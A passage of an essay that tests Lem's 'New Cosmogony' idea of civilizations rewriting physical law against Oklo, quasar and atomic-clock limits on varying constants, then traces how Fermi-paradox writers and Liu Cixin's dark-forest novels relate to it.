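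Geologists can check whether the constants of physics were different in the distant past by studying a uranium deposit at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, that became a natural nuclear reactor about two billion years ago. One form of samarium, samarium-149, absorbs neutrons very readily because their energy happens to match a narrow resonance in its nucleus. A small change in the constants would have moved the resonance away from that energy. *Search for Variations of Fundamental Constants* (2022) explains that the ore has only about 0.02 atoms of samarium-149 for each atom of samarium-147, compared with 0.9 in normal samarium. Most of the samarium-149 was evidently lost by absorbing neutrons from the reactor.

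Damour and Dyson (1996) calculated from this, in *The Oklo bound on the time variation of the fine-structure constant revisited*, that two billion years ago the constant was at most 1.2 parts in ten million higher than it is now, and at most 0.9 parts in ten million lower. The average change since then is therefore less than 7 parts in 10<sup>17</sup> per year. *Constancy of the Constants of Nature* cites a later analysis of cleaner samples by Fujii and colleagues, who found a drift of −0.2 ± 0.8 parts in 10<sup>17</sup> per year.

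The Oklo limits are less secure than the clock limits. One analysis of the ore allows either no shift in the resonance or a shift corresponding to a change of about one part in ten million in the fine-structure constant. *Searching for variations in the fine-structure constant and the proton-to-electron mass ratio* (2012) points out that the resonance depends even more strongly on the masses of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Oklo therefore limits changes in the fine-structure constant only if those masses stayed the same relative to the strength of the nuclear force.

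Light from quasars provides evidence from further back in time. It passes through clouds of gas on its way to us, and the atoms in each cloud absorb particular wavelengths, whose spacing depends on the fine-structure constant at that time and place. Martins used 27 measurements of this constant from clouds that absorbed the light roughly 6.5 to 11 billion years ago, and 18 measurements of the mass ratio reaching back about 12 billion years. Neither constant shows a significant change at the level of a few parts per million. The astronomer John Webb and colleagues had earlier used spectra from telescope archives to report that the fine-structure constant varies across the sky by about ten parts per million. Martins relied on observations made specifically for such tests, which he expects to be more reliable.

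### What that rules out

Testa gives no rate for his changes, saying only that they are inexpressibly slow compared with a human life. No measurement can refute this, because a defender can always propose a slower rate. But we can use other numbers in the lecture to work out how slow the changes would have to be.

The Players are supposed to have been rebuilding the microworld during a silence of at least 100 million years. Within two standard errors, the newest clock result allows the fine-structure constant to be falling by at most 3 parts in 10<sup>19</sup> per year. At that rate, it would have fallen by 3 parts in 100 billion over 100 million years. Theorists estimate that it would have to change by a few percent to stop stars from making carbon. Testa calls the Players' project a monumental reconstruction, but if it involves this constant, they have barely changed it.

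Some of his colleagues suggest faster changes, with physics half a billion years ago different enough for the laws of mathematics to differ too. If the fine-structure constant had fallen steadily by one percent since then, it would be falling tens of millions of times faster than atomic clock measurements allow.

The Players might work in bursts, with long pauses in between, and we might be living in a pause. Clocks can't rule that out, but Oklo and the quasars limit the total change the bursts could have caused. The constants may also have already reached their final values, in which case the Players no longer have a reason to keep quiet about their work on them. Or the Players might be changing something that doesn't affect any of these constants, and null results for the constants can't rule that out.

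The quasar measurements count more against Acheropoulos's history than against Testa's prediction. Acheropoulos dated the clashes between different physics to five or six billion years ago. All 27 of the clouds in which Martins compared the fine-structure constant are older than that, so they should belong to the honeycomb. Yet their fine-structure constants match ours to within a few parts per million. Testa could date the unification of physics earlier, but not by much, because the oldest civilizations probably appeared no more than six or seven billion years ago. Many of these clouds therefore had the same physics as ours before there was anyone to arrange it.

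## How have writers on the Fermi paradox and the dark forest used the idea?

Ćirković brought Lem's lecture into the scholarly literature on the Fermi paradox, but only after his long 2009 review of the subject, *Fermi's Paradox*. In the review, he credits Lem with some of the deepest thoughts on the paradox and borrows two of his phrases for it, *silentium universi* and the "absence of cosmic miracles". He also lists the main solipsist hypotheses, his term for explanations in which others are or were here but we fail to see it. The list ranges from flying saucers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, but it does not include Lem's Players.

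Milan Ćirković's book *The Great Silence* (2018) sorts 36 hypotheses about the Fermi paradox into four classes, and "New Cosmogony" is the last of thirteen in the solipsist class. Damien Broderick (2019), a science fiction writer who reviewed the book, quotes its definition of the hypothesis. In this hypothesis, the Players are billions of years older than humanity, and nobody can tell their artefacts from natural processes. They process information at so low a level of the environment that we mistake it for the laws of physics, and they plan to alter those laws to bring about new stages of cosmic evolution. Observable reality is therefore partly artificial, and the paradox disappears.

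Ćirković's definition is simpler than Lem's idea because it keeps the Players but leaves out the Game. In the lecture, the danger of rivalry explains why physics is uniform, why nothing travels faster than light and why the Players stay silent. In Ćirković's definition, the Players need no motive for silence, since we could not recognize their activity anyway. This avoids the problem of how they coordinated, but it no longer explains any particular law.

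Ćirković grades each hypothesis from A to F. According to a reader's review on Goodreads (2018), New Cosmogony gets a B and is among Ćirković's five favourites. Half of the 36 hypotheses get a D or an F, and only two get higher than a B. In the Gaian Window (A-minus), few planets ever develop a stable feedback between life and climate. In Deadly Probes (B-plus), self-replicating machines roam the galaxy destroying intelligent life.

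According to CERN Courier's review (2018), the grades measure how fully each hypothesis would solve the paradox. Ćirković could therefore give the idea a B while thinking it very unlikely to be true. Broderick calls the grades "rather subjective", and Ćirković admits in his introduction that philosophical and aesthetic preferences still count for a lot in this field.

Broderick thinks New Cosmogony is perhaps the most radical explanation in the book and says it "has its appeal". He prefers the Transcension hypothesis, which holds that biological and machine minds converge on a shared state that may lie beyond spacetime as we know it. He admits he once wrote a novel about it.

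The astronomer Jason Wright (2018) objects that Ćirković's whole book starts from an unjustified assumption that some ancient civilizations would have come to dominate the Milky Way's energy budget and that we would have noticed. Wright thinks we have hardly begun to search. If he is right, there is much less silence to explain by appealing to the Players than there is in Lem's fiction.

### Is it really a solipsist hypothesis?

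In the 2009 review, Ćirković calls the solipsist hypotheses "a council of despair", to be tried when all else has failed. He says most of them are untestable, or testable only over immense stretches of space and time. They also conflict with naive realism, the everyday assumption that objects exist outside our minds and that we usually perceive their properties correctly. He thinks it would be a smaller sacrifice to give up either the assumption that the Earth is typical or gradualism, the assumption that the present is the key to the past.

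The complaint about testing applies to Lem only in part, since Testa does at least predict that certain constants will change.

The complaint about realism seems weaker. In the novelist Stephen Baxter's Planetarium hypothesis, the night sky is an illusion that somebody has built around us. In Lem's universe, the stars are where they appear to be, and a physicist who measures the speed of light gets the right answer and is mistaken only about why it has that value. Lem does give up the assumption that physics was the same in the past, which is an extreme way of rejecting gradualism. The lecture still fits Ćirković's definition of the class, because it holds that traces of other minds are in plain view. But it is an unusual member, and the charge of despair fits it less well than it fits the Planetarium.

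Ćirković also applies a test he calls non-exclusivity, which holds that a good solution should need few independent causes. Self-destruction solves the paradox only if every civilization separately blows itself up. A burst of gamma rays that sterilizes much of a galaxy is a better explanation, because a single event accounts for many silent planets. The simulation hypothesis also passes the test, but Ćirković faults the zoo hypothesis, in which advanced civilizations deliberately leave us alone, because all of them would have to keep to the same policy.

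The Players' laws also pass the test once they are in place, because they bind every civilization, including those that would rather not comply. But the laws arose only because many Players independently chose the same ones, and the test counts that kind of coincidence against an explanation. Acheropoulos would say that the choices had a common cause, the strategic situation the Players shared. But that situation leads them to agree only if one set of laws stands out from the rest.

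Younger civilizations are a bigger problem, because the Players' silence does not explain theirs. Ćirković cites calculations by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver that put the median age of Earth-like planets in our galaxy at 6.4 billion years, about 1.9 billion years more than the Earth's. Colonizing the galaxy would take between one million and 100 million years. If intelligence took as long to develop on a planet of median age as it did here, it would have appeared too late to help found the Game but early enough to have filled the galaxy many times over.

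Ćirković makes a similar point in his essay on *His Master's Voice*. If the scientists in that novel had found one other civilization, he writes, they would still have to explain why there were only two. Finding the Players would likewise leave the absence of everyone else unexplained, so a B for solving the paradox seems too high.

*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) argues that technological civilizations either have been rare in our galaxy or are deliberately hiding from us. If they have been common, it is odd that life on Earth has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference. This dilemma doesn't apply to Lem's Players, who have interfered with everything, but it does apply to the civilizations between them and us.

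### Nature as somebody's technology

In *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?* (2016), an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf comes very close to Lem's thesis. He imagines life that has moved into dark matter or stores its data in the photons of the background radiation, and he ends by wondering whether life might be the equations of physics. He cites Lem's *His Master's Voice*, where he finds a similar idea involving neutrinos, but does not mention "The New Cosmogony".

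Scharf's most specific suggestion is that the earliest life might have sped up the expansion of the universe to cool it faster, because anything that does work has to get rid of waste heat. The expansion began to accelerate about five billion years ago, and he says that life could have been evolving for eight billion years by then. Testa's Players also control the expansion, but they do it to keep their distance from their neighbours, whereas Scharf's engineers would have a reason to cool the universe even if they were alone.

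Scharf points out that they might regret it, since the acceleration eventually spreads matter so thin that civilizations run out of fresh energy. The timing also has a simpler explanation. If dark energy has a constant density, it dominates by itself once matter has become dilute enough.

The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder adapts Arthur C. Clarke's line about technology and magic, suggesting that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature. He reasons that searches for other civilizations look for waste, such as stray heat, light and radio signals, and that a civilization that lasts will have learned to waste almost nothing. This explanation does not involve changing the laws of physics. Such a civilization would still give off some heat, because the second law of thermodynamics does not allow a working machine to give off none.

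In *Stapledon's Hawk* (2022), Paul Gilster, who writes the site Centauri Dreams, quotes Schroeder's argument and asks whether a civilization without waste heat would have to be manipulating thermodynamics itself. The question leads him to "The New Cosmogony", which he says he learned about through Ćirković. Schroeder does not mention Lem in the passage Gilster quotes.

The astronomer David Kipping quotes Schroeder's line in connection with his proposal that the first civilization we detect will probably be unusually loud, perhaps near its end. Gilster discusses this in *New Uses for the Eschaton* (2025) and adds that some civilizations may be millions of years old and remain undetected until we go out into the galaxy.

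Other proposals are about laws that favour life. R. J. Spivey suggested in 2011 that the laws of nature are optimised for life. Another Goodreads reader compares New Cosmogony to James Gardner's "selfish biocosm", in which minds that have mastered physics create new universes. Lem's Players instead rebuild the universe they already live in to keep the peace among themselves, and in Schuer's version they do so partly by holding life back.

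### The dark forest

Liu Cixin, a Chinese engineer and novelist, gave the dark forest hypothesis its name in *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second novel of a trilogy. In the prologue, as Fiction Unbound's review recounts, the scientist Ye Wenjie suggests that Luo Ji, a young sociologist, start a new subject called cosmic sociology. She gives him two axioms: survival is the first need of every civilization, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

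Luo Ji eventually works out that two civilizations light-years apart cannot tell whether the other is peaceful, or whether the other believes they are. Waiting to find out is dangerous, because a primitive neighbour may overtake them in a few centuries. The safest course is to hide and to destroy anyone careless enough to be seen. He compares the universe to a forest at night, full of silent hunters. Luo Ji tests the theory by broadcasting the position of a distant star, and somebody destroys it.

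The idea of hiding out of fear is older than the novel. *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies*, an earlier physics paper, includes an "Undetectability Conjecture" that advanced civilizations camouflage their planets because some others are aggressive. Ćirković's catalogue includes "The Paranoid Style in Galactic Politics", a hypothesis in the same solipsist class as New Cosmogony. The *CERN Courier* reviewer remarks that the Paranoid Style hypothesis goes well with Deadly Probes, and the combination is more or less a dark forest.

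Liu's argument depends on how risky it is to attack. Suppose a civilization discovers a neighbour that it could destroy easily and with certainty. If it does nothing, the neighbour will one day destroy it with probability *p*. If it attacks, there is a probability *q* that the attack reveals its position to a third party, which then destroys it. Attacking improves its chances only if *p* is greater than *q*. In a forest full of hunters *q* might be large, so the more dangerous the forest seems, the more reason there is not to attack. Liu's attackers avoid this problem by shooting from places far from home.

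The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) admires the novels but calls the hypothesis absurd. One difficulty is that we still exist. The Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for over two billion years, and a good enough telescope could detect it from other stars. Hunters who fear that any living planet may soon produce a rival have had plenty of time to destroy ours.

Lem's Players keep quiet because they are too far apart to converse and want no interference. They do not expect to be hunted, but they designed the laws of physics to prevent a race to strike first, which Testa imagines happening in a universe without a light barrier. That race would closely resemble the dark forest.

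The barrier also exists in Liu's forest, but there the delay that stops Testa's Players from forming conspiracies stops civilizations from building trust. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes another danger from the same physics. Time passes slowly for travellers near the speed of light. On the vessel in the paper's example, less than an hour passes during a year in the galaxy, so a rival could make a century of progress in about four days of the travellers' time. According to the paper, this vulnerability is a strong motive either for hiding or for sending out probes to destroy potential enemies.

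Distance may reconcile the two pictures. Testa's Players are billions of light-years apart, so an attack would be based on old information and arrive billions of years too late. Liu's civilizations share a galaxy, so their information is more recent and their victims are within reach. Lem's laws might therefore keep the peace between Players but still allow younger civilizations to hunt one another. That would explain why we hear nothing from the civilizations in between, which the lecture does not explain, but the cause of their silence would be fear rather than the Game.

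### Physics as a weapon

Liu comes closest to Lem in *Death's End* (2010), the last novel of the trilogy, where civilizations fight by changing physical law. An alien attacker destroys the Solar System with an object that collapses three-dimensional space into two dimensions, and the collapse keeps spreading. Attackers must first remake themselves to live in two dimensions, or the collapse could destroy them too. Testa's Players also risk being destroyed by their own changes to physical law.

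Near the end of Liu's novel, a character explains that the universe began with ten dimensions and an almost infinite speed of light, and that ages of war have reduced both. In both writers' work, civilizations have set the speed of light, but Lem's Players limited it to prevent war, while in Liu's universe the limit is a result of war. Liu's universe resembles the second phase of Acheropoulos's history, in which incompatible physics collide and destroy civilizations, though Lem's civilizations did this damage by accident and stopped when they understood it.

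Liu also imagines a peaceful use of altered physics. A civilization can slow down light around its own star until nothing, including light, can escape. Others can then see from a distance that it is no threat. This deals with the problem of trust better than any message could, because such confinement is harder to fake than a promise. Schelling discussed the same tactic of gaining an advantage by visibly giving up options in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Lem's Players also restrain themselves, but they keep their freedom to act and impose their limits on everyone.

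These similarities don't show that Liu had read the lecture, though he could have, since it had been available in English since 1979. He also had a starting point of his own. In the early 1990s, according to an article on Big Think, he wrote a computer simulation of up to 350,000 civilizations, each reduced to a point.

The theorist Bogna Konior has written about both Lem and Liu. *Existential Technologies*, an essay on the *Summa*, suggests that "optimal regulation" may mark an advanced civilization, rather than the amount of energy it uses. That recalls Lem's steersman of the cosmos. NYU Shanghai's announcement of Konior's book *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* describes it as applying Liu's metaphor to online life and artificial intelligence, where being visible invites danger. In an interview with *Tank* magazine, Konior credits Liu with the idea that intelligence can show itself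 through silence, withdrawal or deceit. Konior's writing on both authors is not evidence that one influenced the other.
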